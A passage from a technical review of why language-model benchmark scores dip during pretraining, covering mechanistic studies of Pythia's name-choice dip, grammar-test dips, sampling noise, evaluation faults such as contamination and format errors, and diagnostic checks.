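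Whether such errors appeared depended on how many verbs of each type the training set contained and how often each verb came up. Plunkett and Marchman's *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* describes when performance falls and recovers and when it doesn't. The composition of the data can therefore determine whether a network has a dip, even when the data stays fixed during training. In another set of simulations, reported in *From rote learning to system building*, Plunkett and Marchman enlarged the vocabulary gradually, and the network still moved from memorising verbs to treating them systematically.

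The wider dispute was about whether people store grammar as explicit rules. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) concluded that it still wasn't clear who had won after 25 years.

### A dip in choosing between two names

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a dip in the Pythia language models and traced much of it to particular parts of the network. These models train on a single corpus, the Pile, throughout. They had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", because John is handing over the drink. Every test sentence contains the right name once and the wrong name twice. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

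The 160-million-parameter model began near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, about 4 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run, and later rose to nearly 100%. Over the same period it kept getting better at predicting text, as its loss on a fixed sample from the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The sample comes from the training corpus, so the model may have trained on some of it, but by step 2,000 it had completed only 1.4% of its training.

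The model had not yet learned this skill when its accuracy fell. It went from guessing to being wrong most of the time, whereas Crystal lost several points on a test it had been doing well on. A benchmark that required the model to write the answer would have given a score near zero and shown no dip, because at step 2,000 the model's most likely next token was neither of the two names on almost 99% of the prompts.

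Dahiya and Blondin checked that the drop wasn't an artifact of the test. They found the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy using one set of names, then measured again with another set, and the same checkpoint was lowest. Its accuracy was 34.2% with new names and new sentence patterns, and 3% on 34 sentences written by hand in more varied English.

To measure how strongly the model favours one name, they used the quantity

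$$d = \log \frac{P(\text{right name})}{P(\text{repeated name})}$$

which is negative when the model favours the repeated name. At step 2,000 its average was −0.753, which corresponds to the repeated name being about twice as probable as the right one. By the end of training it was +3.790, which corresponds to the right name being about 44 times as probable.

### Tests of the mechanism

A language model processing a sentence keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and updates. In a few early layers, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the vector at the second "John" with the one from a matching sentence in which Alice gives the drink. At step 2,000, this raised the average *d* from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model slightly favoured the right name. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered *d* from +3.790 to −0.333. The information stored at the second "John"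 was therefore harmful early in training, but the fully trained model needed it to favour the right name.

A random vector of the same length worked almost as well as Alice's, with results of +0.167 and −0.336. The early improvement therefore came mainly from removing what the model had stored at that position, rather than from the new name. Replacing the vectors at three other positions also had large effects, but none helped at one stage and hurt at the other. The experiment shows where the harmful information is, but not which kind of information causes the harm, because a vector holds many kinds at once.

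Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the parts of the network that used this information. Attention heads are small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the 160-million-parameter model has 144 of them. Using one group of prompts, they identified the heads that seemed to push the model towards the repeated name. On other prompts, they replaced each chosen head's output at the end of the sentence with its average output over sentences in which no name repeats. An average over many names favours none of them, whereas output from a single other sentence could have introduced a competing name.

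This raised *d* by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.285 in the 410-million and 0.381 in the 1-billion, each at its lowest checkpoint. In a separate 160-million-parameter run with more frequent checkpoints, *d* rose by 0.180. The chosen heads were therefore making the answers worse. All four gains are statistically different from zero, although the error estimates rest on only three or four groups of sentence patterns. On a stricter measure, which also requires the right name to gain on an unrelated name, the effect was clear in only two of the four models.

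A head could raise the probability of the repeated name without copying it from the sentence. To check this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the chosen heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name there. If the heads copy names, their output should favour the substituted name, and in all four models it did. The correct name's lead over its closest rival grew by 0.972 in the main 160-million-parameter model and by between 0.212 and 0.596 in the others. This is the best evidence that the heads copy names.

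Other heads in the fully trained model instead lower the probability of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin identified the most important of these in each model and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, when the next word had to be chosen, this head placed 0.9% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover, and 93% at the end of training.

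They then copied the head's weights from the end of training into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and left everything else in that checkpoint unchanged.

| Pythia model | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy with the mature head | *d* at the lowest checkpoint | *d* with the mature head | Share of the eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35% |
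| 410 million | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.702 | +1.876 | 68% |
| 1 billion | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.543 | +0.984 | 41% |

The last column gives the gain from the transplant as a percentage of the gain over the rest of training. For the smallest model, that is (0.849 + 0.753)/(3.790 + 0.753), or 35%.

The transplanted head could use only what the early model computed, and it worked well, so the early model must already have contained the information needed to suppress the repeated name. It mainly lacked a head that used that information. Other parts of the network also contributed to the recovery, since accuracy was still 78% when Dahiya and Blondin disabled the head in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model.

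A dip like this can occur without any part of the network getting worse. In an invented example, copying lowers *d* by 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 at three successive checkpoints, while suppression raises it by 0, 0.1 and 4.0. Both effects only grow, but *d* falls from −0.1 to −0.8 and then rises to +3.0. In the stability gap, by contrast, new training damages a skill the network already has.

Accuracy also dipped in larger Pythia models. At step 2,000, it was 32.3% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 42.0% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The tests on individual heads, however, cover only models of up to 1 billion parameters. All these dips came in the first few per cent of training, so they are poor evidence about a drop like Crystal's, which began after 345 billion tokens, when the model had presumably long been capable of simple copying.

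### What nine more runs can rule out

A single run can't show whether the dip depends on the order of the training data. A stretch of text shortly before step 2,000, full of passages that repeat names, might have caused it. Dahiya and Blondin therefore tested nine more 160-million-parameter models from PolyPythia, a collection of repeated Pythia runs. Three differed in random seed, three in data order and three in starting weights.

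Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine runs. The lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. In the three runs that changed only the data order, it was 30.7%, 19.3% and 36.3%. Reshuffling would have scattered an unusual stretch of text across the run, and most of it would have arrived long after the period in which the models dip. If such a stretch had caused the dip, the dip should have disappeared in at least some of these three runs.

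The nine runs can't rule out the composition of the corpus as a cause, because they all trained on the same corpus. Shuffling the Pile doesn't change the proportion of passages in which a recent name comes up again. If repeating a name is usually a good guess in such text, copying will lower the loss early in every run, and suppression will help only in the rarer cases where copying fails. Plunkett and Marchman's verb networks are a precedent, since the composition of a fixed training set determined whether their performance dipped.

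Dahiya and Blondin do not establish what causes the order. Suppression may become useful only once a model copies names, or the training data may determine which comes first. Researchers could test this by training models on versions of the corpus with more or fewer repeated names and checking whether the dip changes. The nine runs shared an architecture and a learning-rate schedule, so they cannot show the influence of either.

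Models from other families give some evidence that the Pile isn't essential. OLMo-1B, trained on a different corpus, had an accuracy of 43.7% at an early checkpoint. Replacing the vector at the repeated name helped slightly at that checkpoint but did great harm by the end of training. Two GPT-2 models showed a similar reversal when Dahiya and Blondin altered an early layer. However, all these corpora are largely English text and may share the property that matters.

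### Dips in grammar tests

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, found smaller dips in tests of Chinese grammar. They trained models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books, then tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher average log-probability per token. On several of the 15 grammatical topics, average accuracy over 15 runs fell slightly after about 100 million tokens and then rose again. One was the *ba* construction, which puts the object before the verb.

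The smooth curves in the paper make the dips look tidier than the data alone would. Liu and colleagues fitted the accuracies with an ordinary learning curve plus a multiple of

$$F_u(x) = -\frac{x}{1+x^2}$$

where *x* is the shifted and rescaled number of tokens. This function peaks at ½ when *x* = −1 and reaches its minimum of −½ when *x* = 1, so it adds a small bump followed by a dip. The measured points are better evidence than the fitted lines.

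To explain the pattern, Liu and colleagues examined one type of question in a 410-million-parameter model. In Chinese, one can ask "That man will do what?" but not "Any man will do what?" During the first million tokens, the model began to give "any man" a higher probability than "that man" as an opening, but gave the rest of the sentence about the same probability after either one, so its accuracy fell. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, it learned to give "that man" the higher probability. At around 100 million tokens, it also began to give the rest of the sentence a higher probability after "that man". Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn local patterns first and relationships between distant words later, and that accuracy falls in between.

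This resembles the account of copying and suppression, but the evidence is much weaker. Liu and colleagues didn't alter the model to test their explanation, and they examined only one of 118 types of sentence pair. The timing doesn't match well either, because the model developed its wrong preference within the first million tokens, while the averaged curves dip after about 100 million.

The learning rate could also have contributed to the dips. It warmed up over the first 10% of training, or 300 million tokens, so it was still rising, and changing the size of the updates, when the averaged curves dipped. Repeating the runs with a shorter warm-up would show whether the timing of the dips depends on the warm-up.

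### Early errors that persist

A model's early mistakes can persist through training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with the OPT architecture on 100 million words of English and tested it during training on the 67 sentence types in BLiMP, an English grammar test. For each type, they compared the model's average preference over the first 30% of checkpoints with its average over the last 30%.

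| Early preference | Late preference | Sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 34 |
| wrong | right | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | 24 |
| right | wrong | 0 |

More than two-thirds of the early errors remained late in training. One of the 24 types, which concerns irregular plurals, became correct over the last five checkpoints, so a few others might have done so with more training.

Manna and colleagues suspect that the model starts out by relying on pairs of neighbouring words. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, while "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that uses only neighbouring words favours the ungrammatical sentence. They suggest that this strong early bias leaves errors that later training is slow to correct.

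Manna and colleagues judged 14 of the 24 persistent errors suitable for checking this idea and found that 12 fitted it, as did all 30 suitable types that the model got right from the start. They already knew how the model had done when they made these judgements. They plan a proper test, which would build a model of neighbouring word pairs from the same text and compare its predictions with the OPT model's preferences.

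The method could easily have missed temporary losses of a correct preference, so the empty last row of the table does not show that none occurred. It compares two averages and ignores the middle 40% of checkpoints. A preference that turned wrong in that stretch and then recovered would count as right throughout.

Both grammar studies describe models that follow local patterns early in training, but accuracy recovered in one study while many errors persisted in the other. An early drop therefore does not guarantee a later recovery, even if it happens because the model learned a simple pattern too soon. Lasting declines can also happen on fixed data, as in Michaelov and Bergen's study of the Pythia models.

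### A sudden rise with no change of data

Scores can also rise sharply without a change in the mixture. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. For the first trillion tokens, its scores stayed close to chance, at around 27 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and around 26 on MMLU. Between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, they rose to about 36 and 33, while the data mixture and learning rate stayed constant.

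Li and colleagues can't explain the jump. They suggest that good data and a high, steady learning rate let the model do well before any cooldown, but both had been in place for a trillion tokens by then, so they don't explain the jump's timing. The model may have learned how to handle multiple-choice questions, such as how to match an answer to its letter, which let it show knowledge it already had. Testing the checkpoints on the same questions without lettered options would help check this.

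There was only one run, so the order of the data remains a possible cause, as with Marin's faulty shuffle. Repeating the run with the data in a different order would test for this, like the PolyPythia check.

Crystal's MMLU score stayed at chance throughout Phase 1 and rose after its developers added much more code, but the score might have begun to rise at about that point even if they had left the mixture alone. The jump in Bilibili's model occurred after a similar amount of training computation, measured roughly as parameters times tokens. It began at about 1.9 × 10²¹ and ended at about 2.3 × 10²¹, and Crystal had reached about 2.4 × 10²¹ when Phase 1 ended. The two models had different data and designs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

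## Apparent dips caused by noise and faulty evaluation

A benchmark score can fall even when the model has lost no ability. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of questions in a test, and some from small changes in the weights between checkpoints. A fault in the test can lower a score by much more than either.

### Sampling error in an accuracy score

The questions in a benchmark are a small selection from all the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly. Each question then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the variance of one question's score is

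$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measured scores lie within two standard errors of *p*. If two scores come from separate sets of questions, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large as that of either score.

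| Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Standard error of a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,425 | 57% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,042 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The last row is for a test the size of HellaSwag, on which Crystal's score fell by four points. That fall is about six standard errors of the difference, and chance in the choice of questions would produce one that large less than once in a billion comparisons. On a 200-question test, a four-point fall would be less than one standard error.

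The formula underestimates the standard error when questions are related. If 200 questions come in groups of five, with each group about a different passage, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same questions

Two checkpoints of one run normally answer the same questions, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Treating the scores as independent ignores this and usually overstates the error. A paired comparison looks only at the questions whose result changed. If *b* questions went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the score fell by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the standard error of that fall is

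$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose a score on 200 questions falls from 50% to 45%. The unpaired calculation gives one standard error in every case, but the paired result depends on how many answers changed:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall (points) | Paired standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 35 | 25 | 5 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

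In the top row, nearly all the changes went in the same direction, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the bottom row, many answers changed in both directions, and the losses only slightly outnumbered the gains. If a tenth of Crystal's HellaSwag answers had changed, the paired standard error would be 0.31 points, and the fall would be about 13 standard errors. Evaluators need the result for every question to do this calculation, but a published curve gives only the totals.

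The same caution applies to losses. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open 7-billion-parameter model, tests whether it helps to present general text in order of increasing complexity. With this ordering, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte on mathematics and from 1.99 to 0.81 on code. Only the mathematics comparison used matched evaluation samples, so the developers treat the much larger gap on code as evidence that the ordering helps, but not as a measure of how much.

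### How many false dips to expect

Developers who check many benchmarks at many checkpoints will find some falls by chance. Suppose they track 20 benchmarks at 100 checkpoints and compare each score with a reliable earlier average, which makes 2,000 comparisons. If the model's abilities never change and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected number of false dips depends on the threshold:

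| A fall counts if it exceeds | Chance in one comparison | Expected false dips in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 46 |
| 3 standard errors | 0.13% | 2.7 |
| 4 standard errors | 0.003% | 0.06 |

If the benchmarks rise and fall together, the expected numbers of false dips stay the same, but the dips come in clusters. With 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 37% chance that noise alone makes at least one fall by more than two standard errors at a single checkpoint. A developer who looks through the scores right after changing the data will therefore often find a drop, even if the change did no harm.

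Crystal's fall easily survives this correction, since it would be extraordinary even as the largest of 2,000 falls.

Measuring a dip from the highest point of a curve to the lowest exaggerates the effect of noise. If the underlying score doesn't change, the highest of 100 readings is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the lowest 2.5 below. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the gap between them would be about 6.5 points.

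### Variation between neighbouring checkpoints

A paired comparison can show that one checkpoint is worse than another on a certain kind of question, but the difference may still be short-lived. Each update shifts the weights a little, and a small shift can reverse the order of two almost equally probable answers. Testing on more questions doesn't remove this variation if many answers shift together.

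BLiMP, the English grammar test, has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the difference between two models that score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.2 points if the pairs are independent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* covers 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. In each, the gap between the models that started on artificial data and their baselines had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.0 points across six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, which is several times the sampling error.

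In 6 of the 12 combinations, the gap at step 10,000 had the opposite sign from the average over the six checkpoints. Starting the averaging window anywhere between steps 2,000 and 7,000 still left five or six reversals. Some reversals are unsurprising because several average gaps were close to zero. The gap in the average over ten general benchmarks did not reverse in any combination. On that average, the single-checkpoint and six-checkpoint estimates differed by 0.54 points, compared with 1.50 on BLiMP.

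Most of the variation on BLiMP came from its questions about meaning, such as where a sentence can contain "any" or "ever". The gaps on these questions had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points across checkpoints, compared with 1.5 for questions about word forms and 0.9 for questions about sentence structure. A fall in the overall score could therefore come from a small part of the test.

A longer run in the same paper shows how such variation can look like a dip. A 3-billion-parameter model that had started on artificial data was 3.1 points behind its baseline on BLiMP after 21 billion tokens, 10.3 points behind after 42 billion and 1.2 points behind after 63 billion. After 84 billion, it was 1.3 points ahead. Both models trained on the same fixed mixture, and the model that had started on artificial data stayed ahead on the general benchmarks throughout. Someone who treated the baseline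 as a control might have reported a ten-point dip, but a brief rise in the baseline's score would have produced the same gap.

Nishida and colleagues followed this variation over whole training runs of about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. For most of training, they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which is 4.2 billion tokens for the three largest models and 2.1 billion for the other four. They tested the checkpoints on nine categories of task, with four solved examples in each prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores fluctuated until the end of training in every category except translation.

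To measure the movement, they averaged the absolute change from one checkpoint to the next over the last fifth of each run:

$$\text{MTV} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} |L_{t+1} - L_t|$$

$L_t$ is the score at checkpoint *t*, and *m* is the number of checkpoints. A second measure is how much the answers themselves changed, whether or not they were correct. Larger models weren't reliably steadier on either measure.

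Developers with only one run can find out which benchmarks are noisy by measuring how much scores vary over its final checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. The benchmarks whose scores varied most over a run's final checkpoints also varied most between starting weights (*R*² = 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and over the whole run (0.95).

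These correlations show which benchmarks are noisier than others, but not that the noise stays the same size throughout training. The learning rate is usually low at the end of a run, so the final checkpoints probably understate the noise at the peak rate. The checkpoints just before a suspected mid-run dip give a better estimate of the noise at that point.

Estimating the noise accurately also takes many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues took 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and repeatedly estimated the noise from smaller groups of them. With five checkpoints, the estimate came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value at most 55% of the time. With 20, it did so at least 95% of the time on most benchmarks. The result for 20 overstates the accuracy, because each group contained two-thirds of the checkpoints used to calculate the 30-checkpoint value. With 20 independent, normally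 distributed scores, an estimate would be within 20% of the true value only 78% of the time.

### Averaging and repeated sampling

To smooth a curve, developers can average the scores of several checkpoints, average their weights and test the resulting model, or use voting, which takes the checkpoints' most common answer to each question. Averaging the scores and voting both require testing every checkpoint, and voting works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. Averaging the weights requires only one test, but the developers must have saved all the checkpoints.

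Nishida and colleagues tried weight averaging and voting with windows of 2 to 20 checkpoints. Weight averaging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 47.7% to as much as 48.3% and lowered the standard deviation over the last fifth of its checkpoints from 0.6 to 0.4 points. It tended to raise scores more than voting did, but voting made individual answers more stable. Marin found a similar gap in score with its running average of the weights, so comparing an averaged checkpoint with an unaveraged one can be misleading.

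On multiple-choice questions, weight averaging reduced the standard deviation only from 2.9 to between 2.3 and 2.5 points in several of the windows. If the errors at neighbouring checkpoints were independent, averaging two checkpoints would have reduced it to about 2.1. Much of the variation therefore seems to last for several checkpoints or to come from a slow trend. Two or three low scores in a row are thus weaker evidence of a real dip than they would be if the errors were independent.

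Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 benchmarks, but by less than one percentage point on most individual benchmarks. In a separate test of predicting which partly trained model would finish ahead, a running average of the scores was almost always more accurate than the score from a single checkpoint.

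Smoothing can also hide a short dip that is real. When the window moves forward by one checkpoint, the average over *n* checkpoints changes by

$$\bar L_{t+1} - \bar L_t = \frac{L_{t+1} - L_{t-n+1}}{n}$$

because one score enters and one leaves. A fall at a single checkpoint therefore shrinks to 1/*n* of its size and spreads over *n* points on the curve. The 28-point drop on MMLU-Pro in *K2-Horizon* would appear as 5.6 points in a five-checkpoint average and 1.4 points in a 20-checkpoint average. If the window includes checkpoints from before and after a change of data, a sudden fall also looks gradual, which makes it harder to date.

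Repeated sampling reduces a different source of noise, the random choice of tokens in written answers. Suppose a model solves each of 30 competition problems half the time. The score from one attempt per problem then has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Averaging 64 attempts per problem, as *K2-V2* does for Countdown, reduces this to 1.1 points but takes 64 times as much computation. It doesn't remove the error from having only 30 problems, or the variation between checkpoints.

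### Choosing steadier benchmarks

Scores on some benchmarks vary so much between checkpoints that they barely distinguish good models from bad ones. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar models, divided by the group's average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise, which is the relative scatter of scores between checkpoints. They calculated this ratio for 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different dataset, first using the usual score (accuracy, or the share of programs that work) and then the loss on the right answer in bits per byte.

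| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |

With the usual score, the range of the 25 models' results on GSM8K was only slightly larger than the typical scatter between checkpoints. Models this small can solve few of the problems, so the ratio of range to scatter would probably be higher for larger models. Switching to bits per byte improved predictions of 1-billion-parameter models' results from those of 150-million-parameter models on 90% of the benchmarks.

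Bits per byte is less suitable for detecting dips, because the loss on the right answer can improve while accuracy falls.

Another option is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. For MMLU, a selection of 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and raised the share of correct predictions by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suspect that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

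*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which presents a small Hindi model called LilMoo, applies a similar filter to ten Hindi benchmarks. LilMoo's developers measured the average change between successive checkpoints and the ratio of each benchmark's mean score to its standard deviation. They kept six benchmarks, including the Hindi versions of HellaSwag and MMLU. Scores on one of the six, Global PIQA, were quite variable but still rose reliably with training.

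This kind of selection can hide real dips. The LilMoo developers favoured benchmarks with smooth, steadily rising curves, so a benchmark on which the model temporarily got worse would be less likely to qualify. Rapid improvement also counts as noise in their ratio, because a rising score has a large standard deviation. To study dips, developers would do better to choose benchmarks using a different run or a stretch of training in which they changed nothing.

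### Test texts in an unfamiliar format

Averaging doesn't help when the test itself is flawed, because the error is the same each time. In Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, the loss on samples from Reddit, 4chan and other sites rose after the developers lengthened the periodic decays, and they traced the rise to a space at the end of each test text. In a hypothetical 50-token post, if the log-probability of the final space fell from −4 to −9, the average loss would rise by 0.1, even if the model predicted every word as well as before. In a 500-token article, the same change would add only 0.01.

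A separate, less certain case came later in the run. Marin switched to higher-quality text during the first cooldown, and loss rose considerably on the English part of C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The model still scored 65.3 on MMLU after this cooldown, higher than two comparable open models. In the second cooldown, which used mostly Nemotron-CC text, the loss on C4 fell a lot.

The developers suspect that the higher-quality text was formatted differently from C4, but they didn't investigate. The model may also have become worse at predicting ordinary web writing because the quality filter had removed much of it. Converting the C4 sample to the new format and measuring the loss again would help separate the two explanations. Lowering the learning rate probably isn't the cause, since the second cooldown lowered it further.

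### Contamination that lowered a score

Test questions in the training data usually raise a model's score, but they seem to have lowered the GSM8K score of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. After the first attempt at a cooldown, the model scored 54.7 on GSM8K, almost 22 points below the weakest of the models Marin compared it with. On most other benchmarks, it did about as well as those models or better.

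The developers found that a math training dataset included GSM8K test questions. They had already changed their software to leave out the file with these questions, but the training run used an older copy stored on the cluster. The copied questions also lacked the double angle brackets that mark calculations in the standard test prompt's worked solutions. The developers think the model had learned these problems so well without the brackets that it assigned them very low probability, which disrupted its answers.

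The best evidence is that the same model did much better when the developers used a prompt in the format of the leaked questions. The weights were identical, so a difference in mathematical ability can't explain the gap. However, the better score may partly reflect memorised answers, so it isn't a fair measure of the model's ability either.

In the repeated cooldown, which had clean mathematical data as well as better shuffling, the GSM8K score rose to 69.1, still 7 points below the weakest comparison model. The first attempt had also scored below every comparison model on MATH, a harder benchmark with no known contamination. Contamination therefore probably explains only part of the poor GSM8K score. Marin compared finished models and doesn't report whether the score fell during the cooldown. If it did, the fall would have coincided with a change in the data mixture, and developers could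 easily have concluded that the new data had made the model worse at mathematics.

### A setting lost in conversion

Developers often convert checkpoints from the training format to one that their evaluation software can load. In the Apertus run that added images and audio, this conversion silently dropped a setting for the position encoding. Xu and colleagues report that the converted checkpoints scored lower than the originals would have, and that the conversion therefore caused part of the apparent decline.

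The model's position encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's place in the text. The lost setting was a scaling factor, set to 8 in the main runs. In a common form of this method, the factor divides some of these angles. Without it, a rotation that should be 10 degrees would become 80 degrees, and the model would receive position signals that don't match those it learned in training.

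If every converted checkpoint has the same fault, their scores may all be too low without the curve showing a dip. An apparent drop is more likely when developers compare the faulty checkpoints with earlier ones that they converted correctly. Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the error or identify the affected benchmarks, so readers can't correct the published scores. The fault can't explain the rise in text loss during training.

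## Checks to make before treating a dip as a problem

When a score falls partway through a run, developers usually have to decide whether to keep training before they know the cause. *Bielik 11B v3* warns that a falling score usually means a fault in the data and seldom reverses. But in Crystal and several other runs, scores recovered without any repair.

### Why the published experience conflicts

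Bielik's developers enlarged an existing 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on another 1.1 trillion tokens, with just over half of the documents in Polish. They tested checkpoints on Polish and English benchmarks and treated a marked fall in either language as an early sign of wider problems. They don't say how many declines they saw, how long they waited or which faults they found.

Whether a score recovers with further training depends on why it fell. After a planned change of mixture, the model can adapt as training continues. If a source is missing or corrupted, further training repeats the fault, and there is no reason to expect the score to recover. Bielik's first stage covered over a trillion tokens, and its developers describe no change of mixture within it, so a decline during that stage would have had few harmless explanations.

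A team that intervenes also never sees whether the score would have recovered. Suppose developers rewind whenever a score stays down for 20 billion tokens. Their records will contain only recoveries that took fewer tokens than that, and they will conclude that longer declines don't reverse. Under this rule, they would have counted Crystal's decline, which took much longer to reverse, as permanent. Published reports probably have the opposite bias, since developers seldom describe the runs they abandon.

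### Checks that need no further training

The table lists five checks that use only saved checkpoints and records, starting with those that need the fewest resources. For each check, it gives the result that would favour each explanation. The order and the expected results are inferences from published cases, and no developer has tested the checks as a complete procedure.

| Check | Faulty measurement | Change of mixture | Learning rate | Skills forming at different times |
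|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second prompt format and scoring program | fall shrinks or disappears | fall remains | fall remains | fall remains on reworded questions |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | one low score among normal ones | low scores from the switch onwards | low scores while the rate is high | smooth fall and rise |
| Held-out loss by domain | unchanged | rises where old data lost share | rises in most domains | keeps falling |
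| Logs | evaluation software changed | mixture changed | rate changed | nothing changed |
| Data actually served | as planned | differs from the earlier data | as planned | as planned |

No single row settles the matter. A format fault, for instance, affects every checkpoint that has it, so the neighbours will look low too.

Re-scoring comes first because it can make the other checks unnecessary. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, continued training a model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3 to 25.1, while its scores on 15 other benchmarks rose. The drop seemed to show that the new data had damaged the model's reasoning.

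The next step was to read the answers. On the 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the extracted answer began with the right one 50.4% of the time for the older checkpoint and 69.3% for the newer one. But the newer checkpoint often kept writing after the answer, and the scoring program rejected 63% of its correct openings. About 60% of the unwanted additions began with the marker that opens a web page in the training data.

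The cause was that the training code showed the model the end-of-document token but left it out of the loss, so the model never learned to produce it. Li, Yuan and Xu repeated the training with the same data and settings, changing only the loss to include this token. BBH rose to 66.4, while the share of answers that began correctly hardly changed.

Giving credit to answers that start correctly would have exposed most of the problem before the second training run. But this is too lenient for a final score, because it would count "(A) and (B)" as correct when the right answer is "(A)".

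Reading the outputs is especially useful on small tests. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a system whose word error rate on ten clips nearly doubled in a new version, from 4.46 to 8.42. The whole increase came from one phone number, which the new version wrote in digits and the reference spelled out in words. On the other nine clips, the new version was slightly better.

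The best prompt format can also change during a run. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The ranking of several HumanEval prompt formats changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The model's developers took the highest score at each checkpoint to estimate its capability. For studying a dip, it is safer to plot each format separately, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

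Developers should next score several checkpoints on each side of the dip and compare held-out loss separately for web text, code, mathematics and each language. Training loss is also useful. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, it shifted while held-out loss stayed steady, which suggested that the shift came from how the data was shuffled.

### Checking the logs and the data

Developers should compare the start of the fall with the dates of every change in mixture, learning rate, batch size, text length and code, which they often record in different places. The 801 project went through more than 130 versions of its training infrastructure, with 106 adjustable settings, and its developers built a shared record linking these to checkpoint scores. They found that the order of the data changed when they resumed training with the same batch size but divided each batch among a different number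 of parallel workers, a fault that would be easy to miss in a settings file.

An earlier model's checkpoints can serve as a rough reference. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 fell behind its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor at the same point in training. SmolLM3's loss looked normal and its scores were still rising, so neither curve alone revealed the problem.

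The developers had tested every planned change except splitting the model across processors. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse because the software had given each part of the model the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated. The developers fixed this within a day of noticing the gap, largely because they had already ruled out the other differences.

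Checking the data means counting the tokens that the model received from each source. If *p* is the planned share of a source and *q* is its actual share, the drift of the whole mixture is

$$D = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

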